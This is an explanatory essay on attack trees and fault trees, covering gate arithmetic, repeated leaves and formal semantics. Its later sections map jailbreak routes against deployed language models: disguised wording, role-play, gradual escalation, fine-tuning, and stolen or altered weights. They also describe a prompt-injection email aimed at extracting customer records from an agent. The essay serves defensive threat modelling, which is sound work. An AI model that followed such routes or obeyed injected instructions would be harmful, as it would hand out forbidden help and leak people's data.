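# Attack trees for mapping jailbreaks, and where their AND and OR gates mislead

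## What are attack trees, fault trees and jailbreaks?

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is at the top. Below it, the analyst writes the smaller goals that would lead to it, then the steps that would lead to each of those, and stops when the steps are simple enough to judge one at a time. A fault tree has the same shape, but the event at the top is an accident, such as an engine fire, and the entries below it are the breakdowns and mistakes that could lead to it. Engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s, and security analysts borrowed the form about thirty years later. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to give help its developer meant it to refuse. People who defend language models face many jailbreak techniques, and an attack tree is an obvious way to organize them.

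### Breaking into a safe

The usual example of an attack tree is about opening a safe. In *Attack Trees*, an article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) put "open the safe" at the top and four ways of doing it underneath: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly so that it is easy to open later. Learning the combination divides into finding it written down and getting it from somebody who knows it. Getting it from somebody divides into bribery, blackmail, threats and eavesdropping.

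Each entry in the diagram is a node. The top node is the root, the nodes directly below any node are its children, and a node with no children, such as picking the lock, is a leaf. A gate, a term from circuit design, shows how a node's children combine. An OR gate requires the attacker to achieve at least one of the children, so an OR gate joins the four ways into the safe. An AND gate requires all of them. Schneier's tree has a single AND gate, at eavesdropping, where the attackers must both listen to a conversation and get somebody to say the combination during it.

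It is normal to have one AND gate among several OR gates. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook for software developers, advises readers to build OR trees and says most trees are of that kind. He also shows how easily a reader can mistake one gate for the other. In his outline of an attack on voting equipment, "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" look like alternatives, but the attacker needs both, in that order. When the order matters, analysts can use the sequential AND, a variant that Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs*.

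Once the tree is drawn, the analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. Schneier starts with the simplest values, possible and impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. In his example, the burglar has two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing someone who knows the combination. The analyst can work out any other yes-or-no property in the same way, such as whether an attack is legal or can be done without special equipment.

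An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, since the attacker needs only one, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In the safe tree, eavesdropping is an AND node because the attacker must both listen to the conversation and persuade someone to state the combination. In *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a patent on software for the same method, Schneier (1998) priced the listening at $20,000 and the persuading at $40,000, so eavesdropping costs $60,000.

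The table below gives the full tree with the patent's values, except at the leaves for threats and bribes, where it uses the values from Schneier's article. In the patent, threats are cheap and bribes are expensive, while the article has the reverse. Schneier warns in both that he made up all the figures for the example.

| Node | Gate | Possible? | Special equipment? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
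| Open the safe (root) | OR | yes | no | $10,000 |
| 1. Learn the combination | OR | yes | no | $20,000 |
| 1.1 Find it in writing | leaf | no | no | $75,000 |
| 1.2 Get it from someone who knows | OR | yes | no | $20,000 |
| 1.2.1 Bribe | leaf | yes | no | $20,000 |
| 1.2.2 Blackmail | leaf | no | no | $100,000 |
| 1.2.3 Threaten | leaf | no | no | $60,000 |
| 1.2.4 Eavesdrop | AND | no | yes | $60,000 |
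| 1.2.4.1 Listen to the conversation | leaf | yes | yes | $20,000 |
| 1.2.4.2 Get someone to state the combination | leaf | no | no | $40,000 |
| 2. Pick the lock | leaf | no | yes | $30,000 |
| 3. Cut the safe open | leaf | yes | yes | $10,000 |
| 4. Have the safe badly installed | leaf | no | no | $100,000 |

Analysts fill in each column separately for the same tree, so a threat can be "impossible" in one column and cost $60,000 in another. They can also combine columns. Suppose the burglar has no special equipment. That rules out the lock, the cutting and the eavesdropping, and the cheapest attack left is the $20,000 bribe.

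Schneier then plays a "what if" game in which the safe's owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that bribing them now costs $80,000. Threats become the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, and the value at the root rises from $20,000 to $60,000. Adding $60,000 to the cost of the bribe therefore adds $40,000 at the root, because the burglar switches to threats. With the patent's prices, the same pay rise would not have changed the root value, because threats cost $20,000 there and the bribe was never the cheapest route. The pay rise also doesn't stop a burglar who owns cutting tools and can open the safe for $10,000.

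The main reason to draw the tree is to do sums like these. Schneier's larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but when he compared code-breaking with the other ways of reading someone's mail, such as recording the keyboard while the victim types a passphrase, he found that key length hardly mattered. He also valued being able to use one tree as part of another. An analyst who needs the safe as one part of a bigger system can use the value at the root of the safe's tree and ignore everything below it. This saves a lot of work, provided that events in one part of the tree don't change the values in other parts.

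### From missile accidents to deliberate attacks

Fault trees began in missile engineering. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written around 1963 for the Minuteman nuclear missile, credits the idea to a safety study that Bell Telephone Laboratories completed in September 1962. The French reliability specialist Signoret (2017) names H. A. Watson as the inventor and reports that aviation quickly adopted the method, followed by the space and nuclear industries.

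The root event in Boeing's example was an inadvertent launch, meaning at least that the silo cover came off and the first stage ignited. Three branches led to it. In the first, a fault in the chain of command signals could start the launch sequence. In the second, random failures could cause the launch events without any sequence. In the third, a fault could enter the sequence partway through, after random failures had already completed the steps it skipped. The engineers added this combined branch because the first two could interact, and they wanted to study each of those alone before "tangling with the maze of total interactions".

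A later guide, Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, gives a rule for choosing a gate. If an event will by itself cause the event above it, the analyst uses an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient to cause the event above, and joins those things with an AND gate. In one of the guide's examples, a safety monitor detects a component's failure and prevents the harm, so harm follows only when both the component and the monitor have failed.

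Security researchers adopted the form in the 1990s. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), a survey of more than thirty such methods, traces it to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991, with an example about gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. Amoroso followed in 1994. According to the survey, the name "attack tree" first appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and others. That paper had four authors, including Schneier, and grew out of a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, according to *Attack Tree Origins*, a history by Amenaza, which sells attack-tree software.

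Weiss had published the diagram five years before Schneier applied for his patent in December 1996, so Schneier overstates his role when he writes in *Secrets and Lies* that he "invented something called an attack tree". He has a stronger claim to the name, which appears throughout the patent. He certainly made the method popular. By 2023, a Google Scholar search for "attack tree" returned 7,620 papers, according to Konsta and colleagues.

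Fault trees and attack trees differ in the kind of event at the bottom of the tree. Boeing's ground rules for its Minuteman plan included the assumption that failures occur at random, and under the later guide, analysts take the failure rates of parts from the operating histories of similar equipment. A valve fails at some rate whether or not anyone wants it to, and an engineer can estimate that rate by watching enough valves for long enough. In an attack tree, the events at the bottom are actions an attacker chooses. Schneier's rule for costs depends on this choice, because an OR gate can take the value of its cheapest child only if someone picks the cheapest option.

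In the patent, Schneier described reliability as security "with entropy as the attacker" and held that the analysis could be exactly the same. That seems right for the question of what is possible, because whether a combination of steps opens the safe does not depend on who or what carries them out. It is much less safe for the numbers assigned to leaves. Replacing one worn valve does not ordinarily make its neighbour fail more often, whereas raising one employee's pay turned the burglar from bribery to threats. The value of a leaf in an attack tree therefore depends on who is attacking, what they know and what the defender has just done. Schneier makes part of this point in the article, noting that organised criminals will spend money and risk prison, while bored graduate students will usually not resort to bribery or blackmail.

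### Jailbreaks and safeguards

A language model produces text in reply to text. Companies that release these models train them to decline some requests, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to help anyway, for example by setting the request inside a piece of fiction or disguising its wording. Many jailbreaks work only on particular requests. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden requests in a subject area, and it worries defenders more because a person who has found one doesn't need to find another for every question.

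A safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop a jailbreak. In a deployed system, an input filter can block a message before it reaches the model. This filter is often a smaller model whose only task is to sort harmful messages from harmless ones. If the message gets through, the model may refuse because of its training. If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it, and can withhold it or cut it short. Several safeguards around one model form a stack, and an attack must pass all of them. A model published for anyone to download comes with its refusal training but may lack a full stack, because the people who run it decide whether to add filters.

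Testers measure how well a technique works by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help under a stated test. If a tester tries a technique once on each of 200 forbidden requests and gets real help with 30 of them, the rate is 15%. The rate for the same technique against the same model can change if the test uses different requests or a stricter definition of help. An analyst might still write the 15% beside a leaf of an attack tree, as an engineer would write in the failure rate of a valve.

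*Tree of Attacks*, a jailbreak method that Mehrotra and colleagues published in 2023, is a search procedure in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt and the program discards the less promising versions. Despite the name, it is not an attack tree, because its branches are successive drafts rather than sub-goals.

Jailbreaks may not divide into alternatives and joint requirements as safe-breaking does. The techniques look like alternatives, as the drill and the bribe are for the burglar, which suggests an OR gate. The safeguards in a stack look like an AND gate, since the attacker has to defeat every one. But a burglar who eavesdrops has to listen and get someone to talk, and can improve the microphone without making the owner less talkative. A person attempting a jailbreak often sends a single piece of text, which has to get past the input filter and overcome the model's training.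 The answer it draws out then has to pass the output filter and still be useful. A change of wording that helps at one of these points may hurt at another.

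## What do the AND and OR gates calculate?

At their simplest, the gates determine whether the steps an attacker has completed achieve the goal. Analysts also use them to calculate the root's cost, time and probability from those of the leaves. The calculations are easy, but each depends on conditions that the diagram doesn't show.

A tree with three leaves can show most of this. A thief wants a bank customer's user name and password, and can either trick the customer into typing them into a fake website (step a) or guess both the user name (step b) and the password (step c). The tree's formula is OR(a, AND(b, c)). *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels* (Kordy and Wideł, 2018) uses a longer version of this tree, about stealing money from a bank account. The costs and probabilities given for the three steps are made up.

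### Which sets of steps succeed

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines an attack as the set of leaves, or steps, that the attacker completes. The structure function assigns 1 to every node the attack reaches and 0 to the rest. A leaf gets 1 if it is in the set, and the gates combine 1s and 0s as they combined "possible" and "impossible" in the safe tree. The attack succeeds if the root gets 1.

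With three possible steps, the thief has eight possible attacks, including doing nothing. Five of them succeed: {a}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Only {a} and {b, c} are minimal attacks, because they fail if the thief leaves out any step. The other three include unnecessary steps. Fault-tree engineers call the equivalent of minimal attacks minimal cut sets, and they look hardest at the small ones, since one or two breakdowns can then bring down the whole system.

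Two minimal attacks are enough to describe this tree because it is monotone, meaning that an extra successful step can never turn success into failure. Neither gate can drop from 1 to 0 when one of its children rises from 0 to 1, so the root can't either. A set of steps therefore succeeds exactly when it contains a minimal attack. Listing only the minimal attacks makes the analysis much shorter. For example, the tree for opening a safe has nine leaves and 512 possible attacks, of which 509 succeed, and each of those 509 contains at least one of eight minimal attacks.

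Attack trees and fault trees are the same mathematical object until analysts attach numbers to them. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that their diagrams, structure functions and minimal sets match exactly.

### Carrying values up the tree

An analyst can calculate other values from the leaves of a tree up to its root, as Schneier did with possibility and cost. Each kind of value needs one operation at the OR gates and another at the AND gates. The table lists the usual pairs.

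| Meaning of the root value | At an OR gate | At an AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack is possible | yes if any child is possible | yes if all children are possible |
| Lowest cost | smallest | sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | smallest | sum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | smallest | largest |
| Lowest skill needed | smallest | largest |
| Greatest damage | largest | sum |
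| Probability of the likeliest attack | largest | product |
| Probability that at least one attack succeeds, if steps are independent | p + q − pq | product |

Suppose the fake website costs the thief 5 and each guess costs 3. The AND gate adds the two guesses to get 6, and the OR gate takes the smaller of 5 and 6, so the root value is 5.

Time has two rows because the tree alone doesn't determine which is right. Budde and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has to switch off an alarm and silence a dog. One person doing both needs the sum of the two times. Parts in a machine wear out at the same time, so fault-tree analysts use the largest time instead.

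Another way to find the root value is to calculate the cost of each minimal attack and take the lowest. For the thief, {a} costs 5 and {b, c} costs 6, so the root value is again 5. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues treat this as the definition of the root value and the leaf-to-root calculation as a shortcut. The shortcut visits each node only once, whereas the number of minimal attacks can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that the shortcut gives the right answer on a tree with no shared parts if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. For costs, this means that x + min(y, z) equals min(x + y, x + z), so adding x to the cheaper of y and z gives the cost of the cheaper complete attack.

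Some sensible measures fail this condition. To defend against every attack, the defender has to block all the children of an OR gate but only one child of an AND gate, so the cost of defense is the sum at an OR gate and the minimum at an AND gate. Suppose that in AND(x, OR(y, z)), blocking x costs 3 and blocking y or z costs 2 each. Calculating up the tree gives min(3, 2 + 2) = 3. Calculating each attack separately gives a minimum of 2 for {x, y} and 2 for {x, z}, for a total of 4. The first result is more useful here, since blocking x stops both attacks for 3.

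### One choice or every chance

Now suppose the fake website works with probability 0.3, guessing the user name works with probability 0.5, and guessing the password works with probability 0.4. If all three are independent, the AND gate gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in both kinds of tree. At the OR gate, an attack-tree analyst usually takes the larger of 0.3 and 0.2, so the root value is 0.3. A fault-tree analyst calculates the probability that at least one of the two attacks works, which is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44. The subtraction is needed because the sum counts twice the cases in which both attacks work.

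Adding the probabilities of the five successful attacks also gives 0.44. The probability that the website works while both guesses fail is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. Calculating the other four the same way gives a total of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.44. The attack-tree figure is based on only the most promising minimal attack.

Budde and colleagues find the same gap in their own example, 0.35 for an attack against 0.455 for a failure, and complain that many reviews overlook it. They give two reasons why security analysts prefer the maximum. First, the probabilities of attack steps, unlike the failure rates of parts, are very hard to know, and analysts usually can't find out how the probability of one step depends on another. Second, an attacker may choose the most promising route instead of trying everything.

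The second reason depends on whether the attacker can try again. The maximum, 0.3, is right if the thief gets one attempt, but too low if the thief can set up the website and then guess when that fails, which raises the chance of success to 0.44. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, object that practitioners make this assumption about the attacker's choice when they use an OR gate but don't record it in the tree.

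The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which makes a large difference in this example. Customers who pick an obvious user name may well pick an obvious password too. The AND gate's value is 0.4 instead of 0.2 if every customer with a guessable password also has a guessable user name, and 0 if no customer has both. With the separate probabilities unchanged, the chance that at least one attack works can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on how the three steps overlap.

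### When one step appears twice

The analyst could also arrange the thief's tree by credential. The thief needs both the user name and the password, and can get each from the fake website or by guessing it. The formula is then AND(OR(a, b), OR(a, c)), in which a appears twice. The same five attacks succeed as before, and the minimal attacks are still {a} and {b, c}.

For cost, each OR gate takes the smaller of 5 and 3, which is 3, and the AND gate adds the two results to get 6. But the website (step a) delivers both credentials for 5. The result is too high because each OR gate compares the website's full cost with that of a single guess, even though the website has to be counted only once for both credentials.

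A step that appears more than once in a tree can also be counted more than once. In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, the tree is AND(OR(a, b), OR(b, c)), and steps a, b and c cost 3, 2 and 4. The bottom-up calculation uses b's cost at both OR gates and adds 2 + 2 = 4, but the attacker only needs to do b once, so the true cost is 2.

Kordy and Wideł's full bank tree shows how this can mislead a defender. One online attack costs 140: the thief obtains both credentials by phishing (70), steals the customer's phone to receive the bank's text message (60), then logs in and transfers the money (10). Calculating from the leaves up counts phishing twice, giving a cost of 210. The root therefore gets 165, the cost of a different attack in which the thief films the customer's PIN at a cash machine, steals the card and withdraws money. A bank that relied on this figure might spend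 its money on securing cash machines while phishing remained the cheaper attack.

Repeating a step in the tree doesn't change whether an attack is possible or the lowest skill it requires. A step that requires skill level 4 still requires level 4 however many times it appears. But repetition can make the calculated probability wrong. If the best attack consists of one step that works half the time, and that step appears under two branches of an AND gate, calculating up the tree multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gives 0.25 instead of 0.5.

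Before correcting a tree, an analyst has to decide whether two leaves with the same label stand for one action or two. Bossuat and Kordy (2017), in *Evil Twins*, call them clones if completing one completes the other, and twins if each must be done separately. In their example, a student plans to steal both an exam and its solutions from a teacher's laptop. The student needs to get access to the laptop only once, which takes 45 minutes, so the two access leaves are clones. The steps for copying the two files to a memory stick are twins, even though each takes a minute, because the student has to copy both files. Calculating up the tree counts access twice and gives 210 minutes for the fastest attack, but counting it once gives 165. Bossuat and Kordy mark each label with an index, which is the same for clones and different for twins, and then calculate from the sets of steps that make up complete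 attacks.

Listing every complete attack can take too long on a large tree, so Kordy and Wideł repeat the ordinary bottom-up calculation instead. For the thief's tree, they would first make step a infinitely expensive, which rules it out and gives 6. Then they would make it free, which gives 0, and add its real cost once at the end for a total of 5. The correct answer is the smaller total, 5. If every attack needs the repeated step, only the second run is necessary. Each optional repeated step doubles the number of runs, so ten such steps require 1,024 runs.

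Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, which takes the leaves in a fixed order and branches at each one on whether the attacker does that step. If the thief does a, the attack succeeds at a cost of 5. If not, the thief must do b and c at a cost of 6. Each leaf comes up at most once along any path through the diagram, so its cost is never counted twice in the same attack. The method works for cost and for the probability of the likeliest attack, but not for greatest damage, where unnecessary steps would raise the value. In the worst case the diagram grows exponentially with the number of leaves, but in practice it is usually much smaller. The paper includes a proof that finding even one smallest successful attack is NP-hard when leaves can repeat, so no known method is fast on every such tree.

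### Order and defences

In a tree with only ordinary gates, an attack is an unordered set of steps. The sequential AND adds an order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a pickpocket who relies on luck and must already be walking beside the victim when a traffic accident happens nearby. The reverse order doesn't produce a theft. An attack on a tree with sequential ANDs is a set of steps together with a record of which must finish before which others start. The attacker may do steps with no required order in any order or at the same time.

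This can make the tree non-monotonic. Consider a sequential AND whose first child is OR(a, b) and whose second is OR(b, c). Doing a and then c succeeds. If the attacker also does b, the attack fails under the paper's definition, because every completed step under the first child must come before every completed step under the second, and b is under both, so it would have to come before itself. We can infer little about real attacks from this failure, because it follows from the definition. It doesn't occur if the children of a sequential AND share no leaves. When they do share leaves, the minimal attacks no longer describe the whole tree, and finding an efficient way to calculate values for every sequential tree with repeated leaves was still an open problem in 2022.

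In *Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues add defence nodes, which represent the defender's actions. These can appear at any level of the tree, and an attacker can counter them in turn. In the bank example, the thief can learn the PIN by watching the customer type it, the customer can cover the keypad with a hand, and the thief can get round the hand with a hidden camera. The attack node holds if the thief watches and the defence does not hold. The defence holds if the customer covers the keypad and the thief has no camera. To find the thief's cost, Kordy and Wideł give the customer's action an infinite cost, since the thief can't perform it. The camera costs 75, so overcoming the defence costs the smaller of infinity and 75. Watching costs 20, so learning the PIN this way costs 95 in total.

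In a tree of this kind, an extra step by the thief still never turns the thief's success into failure, but an extra step by the defender can. A defence node works completely or not at all, because Kordy and Wideł define a countermeasure as something that makes the attacker's goal impossible. Modelling a safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten requires numbers that the gates' logic doesn't supply.

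It is easy to attach a defence in the wrong place. Bossuat and Kordy describe a tree in which teachers receive security training so that they won't leave passwords on sticky notes, and the student counters the training by talking a teacher into revealing the password. Persuasion gets the student the password without the note, so it belongs under the OR gate above as another child. Drawing it as a counter to the training gives the wrong values.

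### One picture, several meanings

The climb's result of 6 for the repeated-leaf tree is wrong only if the two copies of a are the same action. If the thief had to build one fake website for the user name and another for the password, the complete attacks would cost 10 for two websites, 8 for a website and a guess, and 6 for two guesses, so 6 would be correct. Researchers have given attack trees at least three kinds of formal meaning, which differ on such points.

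In the propositional reading, each label is a true-or-false statement, and repeating it changes nothing. In the multiset reading, each appearance of a label is a separate action, and an attack records how many times the attacker performs it. Bossuat and Kordy compare the two with a burglar who gets into a building through a window or by picking a lock, and then picks the lock of an office inside. In the propositional reading, the tree reduces to "pick a lock", because that satisfies both steps. In the multiset reading, the burglar has two possible attacks, one with a broken window and a picked lock and another with two picked locks. Bossuat and Kordy consider the propositional reading useful for asking what skills an intruder needs, and the multiset reading useful for listing what an intruder might do.

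Eades (2018) objects in *An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* that propositional logic lets steps be copied or merged freely, which makes no sense if a step is part of a process and uses something up. His alternative is based on linear logic, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once.

In the path reading, an attack is a sequence of actions. Konsta, Di Federico and colleagues (2024) use this reading in *Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* to build trees from logs of attackers' actions. An ordinary AND gate covers every way of interleaving its children's actions, while a sequential AND covers only those in the stated order. They add an exclusive gate, which requires exactly one child, as when an attacker with a single bomb can blow open the door or the window but not both. They also say there is "no common agreement on the meaning of Attack Trees".

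These disagreements affect the numbers. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras*, counts at least three incompatible general definitions of how leaf values determine the root value. He also counts four definitions of the shortest attack time in trees with a sequential AND, which can give different values even on very small trees. He suspects there are so many because researchers often fitted the definition of a measure to the algorithm they were presenting with it. His own framework covers nearly all the published definitions. Its main requirement is that a measure respect the tree's hierarchy, which also lets an analyst reuse one tree inside another. The framework describes these definitions in the same terms but doesn't determine which one an analyst should use.

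Schweitzer (2013) argues that some of this variety is necessary because different applications need different interpretations. That seems right, but the choice then becomes part of the analysis, and readers need to know which interpretation an analyst used to calculate a cost. The goal at the root can also need interpretation. Mantel and Probst (2019), in *On the meaning and purpose of attack trees*, argue that there are several sensible criteria for whether an attack achieves the attacker's goal, and that some automatic methods for generating trees use criteria that are arguably too liberal.

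Oliveira and colleagues take the criticism further and ask what the nodes are. They find published trees whose nodes stand for goals, actions, events, situations and physical objects. In one tree, the root is "SCADA Compromised" (SCADA is a type of industrial control system), a child is "Incorrect estimates to customers", and a leaf below that is simply "Database". The leaf is a minimal attack on its own, but the tree doesn't show what the attacker is supposed to do to the database. They also list six readings of one AND gate, including that its children are parts of the attack, that they cause it, and that they contribute to a goal. The kind of node also matters for the numbers, because a type of event can have a cost, but it is unclear what it would mean for a goal to have one.

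Their paper groups the problems under four headings: ambiguous symbols, missing concepts such as vulnerability and asset, little guidance on how to divide a goal, and poor compatibility with other data and methods. They also hypothesize that two people who separately draw a tree for the same scenario will produce completely different trees, but they don't test this with an experiment. The rest of the critique shows how much the arithmetic depends on labels that the calculation ignores, though it doesn't show any error in the arithmetic itself. Bossuat and Kordy had already found a small example of this problem. In a tree where "access laptop" is an AND gate over "username" and "password", the structure function counts the laptop as accessed before anyone has logged in, because the label on an inner node doesn't add a step. The analyst has to add logging in as a third child.

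### Five assumptions

Careful labels and an exact algorithm remove some of these errors. Five assumptions remain when an analyst uses the gates to estimate what an attacker can do:

1. The branches are complete. An OR gate gives "no" when none of its listed children succeeds, so a missing branch can make the cheapest attack look too expensive and the chance of success look too low.

2. Each leaf has a stable value. The calculation starts from one figure per step. Kordy and Wideł point out that guessing a password is much faster for an attacker with a powerful computer, and usually faster for one who knows the victim, yet analysts often take the leaf and its short label from a library and use them for everybody.

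3. Extra steps never hurt. Ordinary AND and OR gates have no way to represent a step that works by itself and spoils another.

4. Joint probabilities follow from separate ones. Multiplying at an AND gate is correct if the steps are independent, and an analyst who knows only how often each step works alone can't tell whether they are.

5. Steps do not depend on what the attacker learns. An attack in these definitions is a set of steps, with an order if the tree has sequential gates. Neither includes a rule for choosing the next step according to how the system responded to the last one.

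## What does an attack tree for a language model look like?

The root of the example tree is "a deployed assistant gives usable help with a forbidden task". An attacker can reach it either by beating the safeguards of a particular assistant or by finding or making a model that lacks those safeguards. The leaves are broad classes of technique.

- A deployed assistant gives usable help with a forbidden task (OR)
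  - 1. The attacker beats one assistant's safeguards (AND)
    - 1.1 The request passes the input filter (OR)
      - 1.1.1 Disguise the wording, for example by encoding or translation
      - 1.1.2 Ask for the content without revealing its purpose
    - 1.2 The model complies (OR)
      - 1.2.1 Set the request in a role or a story
      - 1.2.2 Give the model a competing instruction or goal
      - 1.2.3 Disguise the wording
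      - 1.2.4 Escalate gradually over several messages
      - 1.2.5 Search automatically for wording that works
      - 1.2.6 Fine-tune the model to comply, using the provider's own service
    - 1.3 The answer passes the output filter (OR)
      - 1.3.1 Get the answer in a disguised or unusual form
      - 1.3.2 Get the answer in pieces that look harmless
    - 1.4 The answer is correct enough to use (OR)
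      - 1.4.1 Get a correct answer from the model
      - 1.4.2 Correct a flawed answer with other knowledge
  - 2. The attacker uses a model without those safeguards (OR)
    - 2.1 Run a model with altered weights (AND)
      - 2.1.1 Obtain the weights (OR)
        - 2.1.1.1 Download a published model
        - 2.1.1.2 Steal a private one
      - 2.1.2 Weaken or remove the refusals
      - 2.1.3 Get an answer that is correct enough to use
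    - 2.2 Switch to an assistant with weaker safeguards (AND)
      - 2.2.1 Find one that will answer the request
      - 2.2.2 Get an answer that is correct enough to use

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. An attacker who fine-tunes through the provider's service may still face the provider's filters, so that leaf belongs under 1.2. Altered weights belong under 2 because an attacker who runs the model on their own computer faces no filter.

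Most of the prompt techniques come from MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts such techniques into two families. In the first, the attacker makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless, for example by using a role or a story. In the second, the attacker uses a kind of input that the safety training hardly covered, such as a rare language or a code. MITRE doesn't assign its techniques to particular safeguards, so where they go in the example tree is a matter of judgement.

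*DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, gives some support for the AND gate at 1. It states that a successful jailbreak must both get past the defence at the input and keep enough harmful intent to draw an unsafe answer. Its system sends each prompt to the model and the defence at the same time, which is a reason to use an ordinary AND gate rather than a sequential one.

If every leaf is a separate action, branch 1 has 2 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 48 minimal attacks, and branch 2 has three. But "disguise the wording" appears twice in branch 1, and a single disguise might both get past the filter and persuade the model. If the analyst treats the two leaves as one action, the number of minimal attacks in branch 1 falls from 48 to 24, because the disguise satisfies both gates by itself. An attack that adds a story to the disguise then has an unnecessary step, so it is no longer minimal.

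Some tree diagrams of attacks are not attack trees because they only classify the attacks. The master's thesis *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) arranges 13 classes of attack and their variants in a tree where each entry is a type of the entry above it. A reader can look up an attack in such a diagram but can't work out which attacks someone would need to combine.

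### Access, choke points and assumptions

Even without numerical estimates, the example tree helps sort attackers by the access they have. Anyone with an account can try most of the leaves under node 1. Leaf 1.2.6 requires a fine-tuning service, 2.1.1.1 requires a computer that can run the model, and 2.1.1.2 requires a break-in. An analyst can list these requirements in a separate column, as Schneier did for special equipment, and cross out the leaves that a given attacker can't reach.

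The right defences differ in the same way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends query limits and detection of unusual activity against people who send many prompts and learn from the replies. For people who can supply fine-tuning data, it recommends restricted fine-tuning services and safety tests after updates. Query limits do nothing against someone who has downloaded the weights.

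The tree also makes it easier to see what a test left out. *SoK* (2026), a systematic evaluation of jailbreaks, assumes that attackers can't fine-tune the model, see its training data or write the opening of its answer. These limits are sensible for a study of prompts, and the paper states them openly, but they rule out leaf 1.2.6 and all of 2.1 in the example tree. A model that did perfectly in such a test could still be easy to misuse if its weights were public.

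A choke point is a place that many attacks have to pass through. All 48 attacks in branch 1 must get past the output filter, so an unbeatable filter would stop all of them, but it would stop none of the three in branch 2. This matters because providers protect their models unevenly, according to the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) from the research organization FAR.AI. Someone who fails with one assistant may do better by switching to another than by trying harder.

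Developers sometimes write a similar breakdown from the defender's side, called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches one for a model with safeguards. The developer divides a broad claim into smaller claims that people can test. An attack tree can help, because each child of an OR gate is a route the developer has to rule out separately.

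Trees are even more useful for agents, which are systems where a language model can use tools such as e-mail and databases. Much of an agent's tree consists of ordinary infrastructure, so an engineer can often check whether a connection exists or an account has permission to do something. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that, in the paper's scenario, answers customer e-mail for a small booking business. A malicious customer attempts prompt injection by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions, hoping that the agent will follow them and send back other customers' records.

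The customer must manipulate the model and the data must leave the system, so these two objectives are children of an AND gate. Van hamme and colleagues give each route to an objective a likelihood, take the highest value for each objective, and then take the lower of the two. The first version of the system gets a risk score of 9, or "very high". Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access blocks one way out, but the score stays at 9 because the agent can still send e-mail and put data into a web link in a chat message. The score falls to 3, or "moderate", only after the owner both restricts who can receive e-mail and cleans the links.

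The likelihood of manipulating the model remains high throughout, so all of the improvement comes from the other child of the AND gate, where the defender has more control. The ratings are expert judgements on a coarse scale, so the fall from 9 to 3 isn't a measured reduction in risk, but the reasoning about exits doesn't depend on the exact ratings. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can only include attacks they know about, and that the paper's scoring may underestimate risk when several moderately likely paths interact.

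A tree this specific describes only one system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) rejects attack trees for that reason. It aims to estimate how much AI helps attackers across many kinds of network, and no single network can represent them all. That is a good objection to using a tree for a general forecast, but it hardly matters to someone defending one deployment.

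### Three trees for a hospital assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of this kind. Nagaraja and Bahsi did not attack a working system but analyzed a representative design for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. The design has a web application, a platform that holds patient records, a language model, and outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases. An orchestrator plans the tasks and passes information between the other components. The study is meant for an early stage of design, which is also when the UK Cabinet Office's *Threat modelling* guidance recommends doing this work.

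They draw a separate tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and disrupting access to the records or the assistant. The trees combine ordinary break-ins with attacks on the model and manipulation through prompts. Interfering with medical procedures, for example, has five branches:

- prompt injection
- taking over or contaminating a user's session with the model
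- manipulating the orchestrator
- tampering with the model
- intercepting web traffic

A jailbreak is therefore only a small part of the analysis, which is mainly about how an attacker gains enough access to influence the model and what the rest of the system does with the model's output.

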